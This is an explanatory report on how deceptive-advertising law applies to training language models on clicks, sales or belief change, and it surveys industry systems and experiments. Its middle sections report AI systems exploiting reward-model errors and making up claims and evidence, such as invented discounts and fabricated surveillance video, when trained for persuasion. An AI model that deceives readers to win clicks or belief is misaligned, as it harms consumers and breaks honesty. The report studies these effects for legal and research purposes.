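# What deceptive advertising law implies for reinforcement learning on persuasiveness

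## What is persuasion training, and what does advertising law forbid?

Persuasion training means further training a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with a score that measures influence on readers. The score may count clicks on an advertisement, purchases, or how far a reader's stated opinion moved. Deceptive advertising law consists of the statutes, agency policies and court decisions that forbid sellers to win customers by misleading them. In the United States, the core of the federal law dates from 1938, when Congress extended the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 from unfair competition to deception of the public. This law becomes relevant to persuasion training whenever a company uses a model trained this way to write to its customers.

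### Training by score

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by sampling from these probabilities, adding the result to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict existing text well, usually hundreds of billions of words. Some of that text is sales copy and political argument, so the model can imitate persuasive styles before anyone rewards it for doing so.

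Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The developer supplies a prompt, such as a request for a one-line advertisement for a running shoe, and the model writes several versions. Each version receives a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then changes the model's internal settings to make versions with above-average rewards more probable and versions with below-average rewards less probable. The cycle repeats many thousands of times. Researchers call the model in training the policy and write the goal as maximising the expected reward, E[r(x, y)], where x is the prompt, y the text and r the reward. In the simplest algorithms, the update for each text is proportional to r(x, y) − b, where b is a baseline such as the average reward of the batch.

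Suppose that four versions of the shoe advertisement draw clicks from 2, 3, 3 and 4 per cent of the people who see them, and the baseline is 3 per cent. The update makes the 4 per cent version more likely and the 2 per cent version less likely, and leaves the other two roughly where they were. The only inputs to the update are the click rates and the model's probabilities. If the 4 per cent version got its extra clicks from an invented discount, invented discounts become more likely in the model's later writing.

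Collecting real clicks is slow and costs money, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict from past results how well a new text would score. They then use its predictions in place of clicks from live readers. They also commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the model being trained drifts far from the one they started with, which helps keep the text fluent.

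Developers use the same method to improve models at mathematics and programming, but there a checker compares the model's answer with the known answer, or runs its code against a set of tests. A wrong answer fails however convincing it sounds. A persuasion score comes from the reader's reaction. If the score counts only how far the reader moved and ignores how it was done (an outcome-only reward), a true claim and a false claim that sell equally well get the same score. Such a reward doesn't favour falsehood in itself, and a true claim scores highest when it sells best. Much ordinary chatbot training falls between these two cases, because people rate the answers and their ratings reflect both accuracy and appeal.

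*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, distinguishes three reasons why a model might produce persuasive text. It may have seen examples in its original training data, a user may have instructed it to persuade, or developers may have rewarded it directly for persuading. Only the last is persuasion training. Jones and Bergen worry that reinforcement learning can find methods its designers did not think of. Researchers have trained programs to play Go better than they can, and a model might similarly find arguments that work on people for reasons its operators cannot follow. Feedback is also plentiful, because marketers already run A/B tests, which show two versions of a message to randomly chosen users and compare the results, and the click data from these tests can serve as a reward.

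Jones and Bergen distinguish kinds of influence that a persuasion score lumps together. Rational persuasion openly uses evidence and argument, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that induces false beliefs. All of these can raise a click rate. Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line always separates rational persuasion from manipulation, and they give the selective use of facts as an example, but advertising law still has to draw one.

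### The federal test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The statute does not define "deceptive". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces it, supplied a definition in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to a congressional committee chairman in which the FTC (1983) drew together decades of decided cases. The test has three parts:

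1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The FTC judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product.

For the first part, an advertisement only has to be likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to prove that it actually fooled a customer or that the advertiser meant to fool anyone. In this respect, the legal definition of deception is broader than Jones and Bergen's, which requires that someone actually hold a false belief.

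The test covers only misunderstandings that a reasonable consumer might have. The policy statement takes an example from a 1963 case. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who sells it under that name is not legally deceiving them. An interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, so a practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers about something material. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would interpret the message.

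Materiality is the part of the test closest to what a persuasion score measures. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not pay to make a claim it thought customers did not care about. Claims about health, safety, cost or how well a product works are usually material too. Where no presumption applies, the agency may need evidence, such as a consumer survey or a higher price for products with the claimed feature. Proof of materiality also establishes harm, because the FTC treats consumers as injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception.

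The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, meaning what it conveys as a whole. It generally does not challenge puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously. It also expects sellers to have substantiation, a reasonable basis for any objective claim, before they make the claim. Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, which need not involve falsehood.

Two of the five commissioners dissented from the policy statement. Armstrong, in *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*, recounts their fear that "likely to mislead" would protect consumers less than the older test, under which a "tendency and capacity to mislead" was enough. Armstrong, an official of the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, thinks those fears proved largely unfounded. The FTC (2025) still relied on the "likely to mislead" test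 in a memo describing its enforcement powers.

In its 1983 statement, the FTC said it would look closely before bringing a case over goods that are cheap, frequently purchased and easy to evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat custom has little reason to lie about them. Readers click on an ad before they have tried the product, so a reward based on clicks alone doesn't give a model this incentive to be honest. Counting refunds and repeat orders as well would provide some of that incentive.

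The FTC has two main ways to act against a company. It can issue an administrative complaint, which goes before an administrative law judge and can lead to an order to stop, or it can ask a federal court for an injunction. A company that breaks a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation. Getting money for consumers is harder. After an administrative order, the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, even though it does not have to prove any state of mind to establish deception. Some businesses, including banks and common carriers, fall outside the FTC's general authority.

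### Competitors, states and private plaintiffs

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act or the other main federal statute, the Lanham Act of 1946, which is best known as the trademark law. Section 43(a)(1)(B) of the Lanham Act, reprinted in Beebe (2019), *BeebeTMLaw 5.0 False Advertising Chapter*, creates liability for anyone who "in commercial advertising or promotion" misrepresents the nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin of goods or services. The section allows "any person" who is likely to suffer damage to sue, but in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2014), the US Supreme Court limited this to plaintiffs who allege harm to their own business, through lost sales or a damaged reputation. A shopper tricked into buying a disappointing product therefore has no claim under the Act, even if the loss was real.

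In practice, this means that rival companies enforce the Lanham Act, and they have good reason to watch one another's advertising. Instead of suing, they can bring a cheaper complaint to the National Advertising Division, the self-regulatory body where Armstrong works. The division applies the principles of the 1983 statement, but it can only recommend changes to the advertising, and the FTC does not defer to its findings.

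Every state has a statute against unfair and deceptive acts and practices, often called a UDAP law. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* notes that every state and the District of Columbia authorises its attorney general to enforce it. Consumers can sue too, but how much this helps them depends heavily on where they live. Carter (2018), in *Consumer Protection in the States*, a survey by the National Consumer Law Center, found that court decisions in Michigan and Rhode Island had left the statutes there covering almost no consumer transactions. Utility companies were immune in 14 states and insurers in 21. Nine states barred consumers from enforcing certain key prohibitions, or from enforcing the statute against certain businesses. Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming required their attorneys general to prove that a business acted knowingly or intentionally, which would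 be difficult where a model composed the message. These counts are from 2018, and legislatures amend the laws often. A company that trains one model and uses it nationwide can face very different claims in neighbouring states over the same sentence.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) regulates similar conduct under one general rule. Article 5 treats a commercial practice as unfair if it meets two conditions. It must fall short of professional diligence, roughly the care and honesty one may expect of a trader in that field. It must also materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or be likely to. A practice distorts behaviour in this sense if it "appreciably impair[s] the consumer's ability to make an informed decision" and so causes a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have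 made. The directive also has more specific rules on misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices, and an annex lists practices that are always unfair.

Influence alone does not meet the definition. The directive's preamble allows accepted marketing that changes how people see a product and what they do, as long as they can still make an informed decision. A reward for purchases, by contrast, rises with any change in behaviour. The preamble also describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". Courts and authorities must judge the typical consumer's reaction for themselves, so a company could not settle the matter with its click data.

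National authorities apply the directive through each member state's implementing laws, according to the European Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* page. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which it presented in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The proposal would repeal the directive, re-enact its substance as a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations for digital business, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) left open whether the text would protect consumers well in relation to AI agents.

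The United Kingdom wrote the 2005 directive into UK law while it was still an EU member. Since April 2025 the relevant rules have been in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which keeps the average-consumer standard and the division into misleading and aggressive practices. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide, without going to court, that a trader has broken the rules and fine it up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Local Trading Standards services also enforce the Act, through the courts.

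### Commercial speech and its borders

American advertising law can restrict as much as it does because the Constitution protects advertising less than other speech. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the US Supreme Court defined commercial speech as "expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". The First Amendment protects commercial speech because it informs people, so it does not protect misleading commercial speech, which the government may ban outright.

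Truthful advertising has more protection, as the facts of the case show. New York had banned electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity, in order to save energy. The Court accepted that the state's interest was substantial and that the ban directly served it, since the utility would hardly have fought the ban unless it expected advertising to raise sales. But the Court struck down the ban because it covered more speech than the state needed to restrict. An advertisement's success in changing behaviour was therefore not enough reason to suppress it. To defend a rule against persuasion training that also covered accurate and lawful advertising, the state would likewise have to show a substantial interest, a direct connection between the rule and that interest, and a close fit between the two.

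Most of this law applies only to commerce. The FTC Act covers conduct "in or affecting commerce" by businesses that operate for their own profit or that of their members. The Lanham Act's false advertising provision covers commercial advertising and promotion, and the European directive covers traders who promote, sell or supply products. These laws normally don't cover a campaign message or an argument between friends. The Congressional Research Service's *False Speech and the First Amendment* (2022) describes how courts have struck down broader laws. The Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals in 2012, and a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against false statements about candidates in 2016. Narrower rules remain in force, including fraud and defamation law and the ban on false statements about who may vote. But if a company trained a model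 to shift opinions on immigration or abortion and measured its success with each reader, hardly any of the law described here would apply until the company used the model to sell something.

### Two measures of effect

Advertising law judges commercial messages by their likely effect on readers, and persuasion training optimises an overlapping but different effect. Wording that earns a higher purchase reward has changed what people choose, which is close to what lawyers mean by material, although a catchier rhythm can raise sales without conveying any information. A reward based only on outcomes leaves out the other half of the legal test, which is whether the wording was likely to mislead a reasonable reader. Can a body of law built around misleading wording set limits on training that rewards only the effect on choices?

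## How do companies train models to write text that sells?

Companies that train models to sell mostly start from records they already have of which advertisements people clicked, what they bought, and which sales conversations ended in an order. This practice predates today's chatbots. In *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023) survey a field that began with fill-in templates and programs that copied sentences from a seller's web page. They name Hughes and colleagues as pioneers of reinforcement learning for ads, in 2019. Hughes and colleagues used predicted click-through rate (CTR) as the reward. CTR is the number of clicks on an ad divided by the number of times it appears.

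Researchers soon found that the models invented claims. In 2021 a team led by Xiting Wang added a reward term that discouraged certain phrases unless they appeared in the seller's material. Murakami and colleagues report that without this term, a significantly larger share of the generated ads contained unsupported claims. Typical examples were "free shipping" and "official site", which attract readers whether or not they are true.

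### Meta's AdLlama

Businesses that advertise on Facebook can use a Meta feature called Text Generation. The advertiser types an ad, a language model suggests rewrites, and the advertiser selects up to five versions to run. The first model behind the feature, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate a curated set of ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a successor, AdLlama, on the behaviour of Facebook users. Meta started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, a small model that had already gone through a round of imitation training.

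The training data came from an older tool that let advertisers test several of their own texts for one ad. Meta therefore had records of ads with the same image, title and target audience that differed only in the body text. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and arranged them in about 7 million pairs. In each pair, they treated the text with the higher click-through rate as better.

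They then fitted a reward model to these pairs, assuming that the probability of text y₁ beating text y₂ for a prompt x depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give each text a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring text's chance to about 73 per cent. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed winners as probable as possible. On pairs held out of training, the reward model picked the winner about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the errors probably come from noise in the data. At a CTR of 3 per cent, 2,000 showings produce about 60 clicks, and chance alone commonly moves that count by seven or eight.

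In the last step, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to score well with the reward model. PPO makes many small updates and limits the size of each. The goal was to maximise the average value of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀) − α · length(y)

The first term is the predicted appeal of the ad. The second penalises the model in training, π, for drifting from a fixed reference model, π₀, normally the same model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the texts that π writes. The third term penalises each token (a word or piece of a word), because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. The constants β and α weight the two penalties.

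Even with these penalties, the score kept rising after the ads started to get repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the model exploiting errors in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. They dealt with it by using a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose which saved version of the model to use.

Nothing in the objective depends on whether an ad is true. The reward model receives a prompt and an ad text, with no separate record of the product or its price to check claims against. The KL term discourages unusual wording, whether accurate or not. Neither the paper nor its supplement describes any reward or filter for truthfulness. The supplement mentions that machine-written examples used for the earlier imitation model contained more invented content than examples written by people. The limitations section discusses creativity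 and keeping to an advertiser's tone, but not accuracy. Meta may screen ads for false claims at another stage. Advertisers also had to select a text before it could run, and could edit it first, so a person who knew the product had a chance to remove an invented offer.

Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 advertisers in the United States from 16 February to 25 April 2024, randomly giving each one either AdLlama or the best imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 per cent higher CTR (roughly 3.3 per cent instead of 3.1; p = 0.0296). The reported standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 13 per cent for this relative increase. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more ad variations, though no more ads. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain in CTR may come from having more of them to choose from.

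Advertisers usually want sales, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a stand-in because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. The training was offline, meaning AdLlama learned from past ads written by people and received no feedback on the ads it wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AdLlama's ads back into training, so that it could follow new trends and try formats missing from the historical data.

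### Learning from live tests at Alibaba

Alibaba has trained a model on shoppers' reactions to machine-written text. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) generated a million product titles for 200,000 items on a large shopping platform. For two weeks, the platform used 5 per cent of its traffic to show shoppers these titles and the existing human-written ones. Whenever a generated title had a higher click-through rate than the human-written one for the same item, the researchers used the two as a training pair.

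The team used direct preference optimisation, which does not need a separate reward model. It trains the language model to make the winning text in each pair more probable relative to the losing text, again measured against a reference model. The objective has no term for accuracy. Pairs counted for more if the title won by a wide margin, and for half as much if the same title failed to win in a parallel test group.

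In later tests, titles from a model that was only given instructions drew 9.83 per cent fewer clicks per showing than human titles, while titles from the trained model drew 4.76 per cent more. On the platform's full traffic, where the system has run since late 2024, the gain was 1.11 per cent. The gains need not all come from doubtful claims. Chen and colleagues describe many human titles as stuffed with keywords and hard to read, and a shorter title can win clicks by being clearer.

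### Rewards for accuracy at Baidu

The Chinese search company Baidu includes accuracy in its training reward. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose main reward is a predicted conversion rate, the share of showings that lead to a click and then to a purchase or another action the advertiser wants. Further rewards cover length, format, variety and relevance to the product. A correctness reward penalises factual errors, and a "risk control" reward, based partly on past violations, discourages exaggerated or misleading claims. If the model uses a blacklisted term, the algorithm penalises that specific term by lowering its probability.

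Wang and colleagues first set out to maximise conversions while keeping quality and variety above fixed minimums. They find this hard to solve at scale, so they combine everything into one reward, and requirements "originally defined as hard constraints, are softened". Enough extra predicted sales can then make up for a lower quality score, whereas a hard constraint would have ruled out any ad below the minimum, however well it sold.

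Baidu also trained versions of the model with only some of the rewards, which showed that the goals conflict. With rewards for length and format alone, semantic quality (a combined score for correctness, relevance and risk control) was 0.881 after 150 training steps. Adding the conversion reward raised predicted conversions from 0.128 to 0.450 per cent, but semantic quality fell to 0.658. The complete system, which added the other rewards, reached 0.939 on quality, but predicted conversions fell by more than half, to 0.203 per cent. The drop in quality to 0.658 shows that a conversion reward can push a model away from accurate and relevant text, though it does not measure deception alone, because the score penalises irrelevant ads as well as false ones.

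In live use, RELATE raised conversions by 9.19 per cent over an older production model. A newer model that only imitated successful ads raised them by 5.25 per cent over the same baseline, so reinforcement learning seems to account for a little under half of the improvement. Baidu's automated screening passed 93.98 per cent of RELATE's texts, compared with 82.70 per cent of the imitation model's, but about one in seventeen of RELATE's texts still failed.

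*INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Baidu system, which checks each ad against the web page it leads to. A language model drafts a description, receives written criticism from other models, and revises the draft. In one example, the draft for an electric piano promised free shipping, the same kind of made-up claim that researchers had found in 2021. The checking model found no such offer on the seller's page, and the revised ad mentioned door-to-door delivery, which the page did offer. The drafts had a slightly higher average predicted CTR than the final versions.

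INTERACTOR's reward is also a weighted sum, and Wei and colleagues report weights of 1 for useful knowledge, 2 for consistency with the page, and 5 for predicted CTR. The first two are pass-or-fail scores, while predicted CTR averages about 12 per cent. An ad that fails the consistency check loses two points, and its predicted CTR would have to rise by 40 percentage points to make up for this. A false claim will rarely add that much, so the softened constraint is fairly strict. Even so, about 13 per cent of the finished descriptions failed the consistency check in testing, as did about 14 per cent of those in the health category.

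An ad can be consistent with the seller's page and still be untrue, because the page itself may exaggerate. Baidu therefore runs a separate process with more than 100 rules and models that delete unsuitable ads, including health ads that make unsupported claims about treatment. INTERACTOR has served more than 140,000 advertisers since late May 2026, and in a live test it raised advertising revenue by 0.74 per cent. Each day Baidu updates the click model used in INTERACTOR's reward.

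### Agents that hold sales conversations

By 2026, companies were also training agents that talk with customers. An agent can ask what a customer needs, answer objections and propose a purchase, so a misleading impression may build up over several messages.

A company can increase sales without rewarding its model for them. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that starts sales conversations with users of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The system uses personal details such as a user's credit limit and interest rate. It is rewarded for replies that sound natural, fit the conversation and the user's profile, and meet the user's needs. In a 14-day live test, conversions rose by 16.53 per cent. A legal rule limited to models rewarded for sales would not cover this system.

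Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, has experimented with a more direct reward. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, a study with Meituan researchers, score each finished conversation as

α · (1 if the customer converts, otherwise 0) − β · (penalties for violations)

The violations include prohibited terms and false promises. Another language model simulated the customers in training, and a separate model judged whether they intended to buy. The best version converted 24.44 per cent of the simulated customers, compared with 22.88 per cent for a standard method. Yang and colleagues also count a lower "identity detection rate" as an improvement. They do not define the measure, but they link high values to robotic replies, which suggests it measures how often customers recognise the agent as a machine.

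Penalties can also target specific sales tactics. *IB-RL* (2026), a paper on agents for telephone sales, includes a table for scoring an agent's behaviour on three scales. Vague pricing, a false claim to have the lowest price, exaggerated guarantees and manufactured urgency each lower the score on one scale by 0.15 and don't affect the other two.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest published test of a conversational seller, an agent called Javo trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. After learning to imitate sellers, the model trained on 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in a conversation. In each pair, the preferred message came before progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. This signal is cruder than a randomised test because a message that precedes a sale may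 not have helped cause it. A further 34,000 examples taught the model not to offer discounts outside the shop's policy or make claims missing from the shop's catalogue.

From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different versions of their service. Revenue per visitor was 10.0 per cent higher with Javo than with no agent. Among visitors who started a chat, Javo converted 21.6 per cent more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same tools and safeguards. On sites with human sales staff, Javo converted about as many customers as the staff did, and each conversation cost 1.8 per cent as much. Both AI agents told customers that they were AI.

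The study's own audit did not find that the gains came with more false claims. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 per cent of Javo's messages and 0.56 per cent of the GPT-5.2 agent's. An output filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements from both agents before customers saw them, so these figures describe the whole service, not just the model. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review. In a separate benchmark with simulated customers, a version of Javo trained without the 34,000 restraining examples sold slightly better than the finished model, scoring 7.13 out of 10 against 7.01. It scored 58 per cent on a test of following shop policy, compared with 73 per cent for the finished model.

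## Does training for persuasion make models deceive?

Persuasion training made models deceive more in most published experiments, though not for every model or task. The effect ranges from a few extra misleading pitches per thousand to about five more invented facts per conversation. All of this evidence comes from research settings, where researchers can train a model on influence alone and count its false claims before and after. There appears to be no public audit that compares a deployed advertising model's claims before and after training on clicks or sales. The reports on Baidu's RELATE and on Javo come closest, but neither isolates training's effect on false claims.

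### Sales pitches picked by simulated buyers

The experiment most like ordinary advertising is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). Two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. They worked from product descriptions, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. Their instructions were to write one paragraph that would encourage customers to buy while "staying true to the provided description". The model wrote two pitches for each product. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 customers with different biographies, and each customer chose which pitch to buy from.

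From each pair of pitches, El and Zou kept the one that most customers preferred and trained the model to imitate it. This method, rejection fine-tuning, minimises the average of −log π(m|a), where a is the product description and m is the winning pitch together with the reasoning the model wrote before it. A variant called text feedback also trains the model to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. Both methods imitate selected examples in a single pass through the data, rather than using policy-gradient reinforcement learning as Meta did for AdLlama, so the pressure to persuade was fairly mild.

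To detect misrepresentation, El and Zou gave GPT-4o the product description and the pitch and asked it a question based on Section 5 of the FTC Act.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
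| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

The relative increases look much larger than the absolute ones. With 1,024 test pitches, a rise of 57 per cent means about 15 flagged pitches instead of 9, and a rise of 14 per cent means about 27 instead of 23.

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning gave Llama the 6.3-point gain and raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. Text feedback produced the 14.0 per cent rise, with a gain of 5.9 points. The "sales" figure measures how far the share of head-to-head contests won exceeded one half, so it doesn't mean that a shop would sell 6.3 per cent more. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's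 increases in disinformation and populist language.

GPT-4o graded each set of pitches three times. It flagged 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54 per cent of the untrained Llama's pitches, and 2.73, 2.54 and 2.54 per cent after text feedback. Two of the three gradings showed no difference, so the 14 per cent rise could easily be noise. Qwen's increase under rejection fine-tuning is more reliable, because every grading after training was higher than every grading before it. But Qwen's pitches hardly sold better, so this result does not show a model gaining sales by being less truthful. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches, which would have shown whether this kind of fine-tuning makes a model less accurate regardless of what customers prefer.

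Their clearest sales result comes from a second set of experiments, in which they described the simulated customers by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama trained with text feedback won 57.1 per cent of contests against the untrained model, and the share of its pitches that were flagged rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent. All three gradings showed an increase here.

The grading question is whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, which is not quite the same as whether the pitch misdescribes the product. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but 20 is too few to estimate error rates reliably when only a few pitches in a hundred are flagged. The examples are easier to judge. Before training, the model's pitch for a smartwatch case did not mention the material. After rejection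 fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone, which the seller's description does not mention.

El and Zou also showed 38 real people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one from the original Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The trained version won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly its share with simulated customers. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the certainty because it treats the choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them. The test supports using simulated buyers to measure appeal, but it did not measure deception because nobody asked the participants what the descriptions had led them to believe about the products.

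Training did not always make the models less accurate. When El and Zou used text feedback to train Llama to write social media posts about news articles, simulated users liked the posts more, yet the share containing figures that were not in the article fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. The same training raised that share from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent for Qwen.

### Belief change as the only goal

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, applied much stronger pressure. (This is a different team from the one that built Baidu's INTERACTOR.) They used records of 1,221 criminal cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model played the prosecutor and received a numbered list of the evidence, which a larger model playing a juror could not see. The prosecutor argued for conviction over three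 rounds, and the juror stated a probability of guilt after each one. Because the researchers knew all the evidence in each case, they could identify claims that the prosecutor had made up.

The reward for a game was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f

where μ₀ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start, μ₃ is the probability after three rounds, and f is a score for using the right output format. Apart from that formatting term, this is an outcome-only reward. Wei and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but honesty earned no reward.

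A "stubborn" juror started with a 10 per cent probability of guilt and had instructions to demand decisive evidence. Training against this juror raised the average increase in that probability from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger, out of a possible 90. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence. By the end of training, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73 per cent of games for a model trained against a neutral juror who started at 50 per cent. If customers respond as these jurors did, training on a sceptical audience would make a model more likely to fabricate.

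Training also increased fabrication in settings it didn't cover. Wei and colleagues had the two models trained as prosecutors sell houses in 211 scenarios and give nutrition advice in 28. Both fabricated substantially more than before training, and the 8-billion-parameter model's fabrications more than doubled. A company could therefore train a model to sell one product and find more false claims in what it writes about another. In separate tests, the trained models often failed to identify their own fabrications as false, which complicates any question of intent.

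Some features of the design probably enlarged the effect. The juror was instructed that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", so an invented witness counted as much as a real one, and there was no defence lawyer. Shoppers can be suspicious, read reviews or return a product, so the setting is closer to advertising for products whose claims buyers cannot easily check, such as a food supplement said to prevent illness.

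Another concern is that the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both played the juror and audited the transcripts. Doctoral students reviewed 30 transcripts and agreed with 95 per cent of the auditor's verdicts. But they were reviewing verdicts the model had already given, which tends to raise agreement, and none of the 30 came from a model trained on belief change alone, so the main result has no direct human check. Even so, a sixfold increase is hard to attribute to grading errors, because the auditor counted only specific facts, such as a named person, an object or a date, that appeared nowhere in the evidence.

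### Which tactics the reward favours

Wei and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with larger changes in belief. They collected 8,800 transcripts, using prompts that encouraged different styles of argument, and recorded which of 42 tactics appeared in each. Some cases are easier to win and some prompts produce better arguments, so the researchers subtracted the average effects of the case, the model and the prompt before calculating how strongly each tactic was associated with the juror's final belief.

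Misrepresentation, false information and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what to conclude, for instance that guilt is now over 90 per cent likely) were among the tactics most strongly correlated with larger shifts. Logical appeal and anchoring, which means giving the listener an early reference point, also correlated with larger shifts, so honest argument was rewarded too. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could favour whichever ones the model found most easily. These correlations don't establish how much a false claim adds by itself, partly because a transcript that used one tactic often used others.

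Wei and colleagues' classification does not follow advertising law. They class belief coercion as misaligned, even though it need not involve a false statement. They class time pressure and appeals to scarcity as acceptable, but a seller who invents a deadline or shortage may well be deceiving customers. The counts of fabrication and misrepresentation are the most useful for the legal question.

### What happened with human listeners

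*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, later published in *Science*. In these, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model set up to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims. The model's accuracy ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

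One of their methods resembles training on sales data. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the reader. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This selection did not change the persuading model itself, so it was a milder intervention than reinforcement learning. With two open Llama models, selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Separately training the models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and had no clear effect on persuasion.

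Accuracy fell further when several methods were combined. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, personal information and training would move people's opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions. The model would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent would be inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. Training accounts for only part of that difference, since instructing a model to use plenty of facts and evidence also made some models less accurate.

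They also found that the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and that its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained either version, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a reward for persuasion caused these differences.

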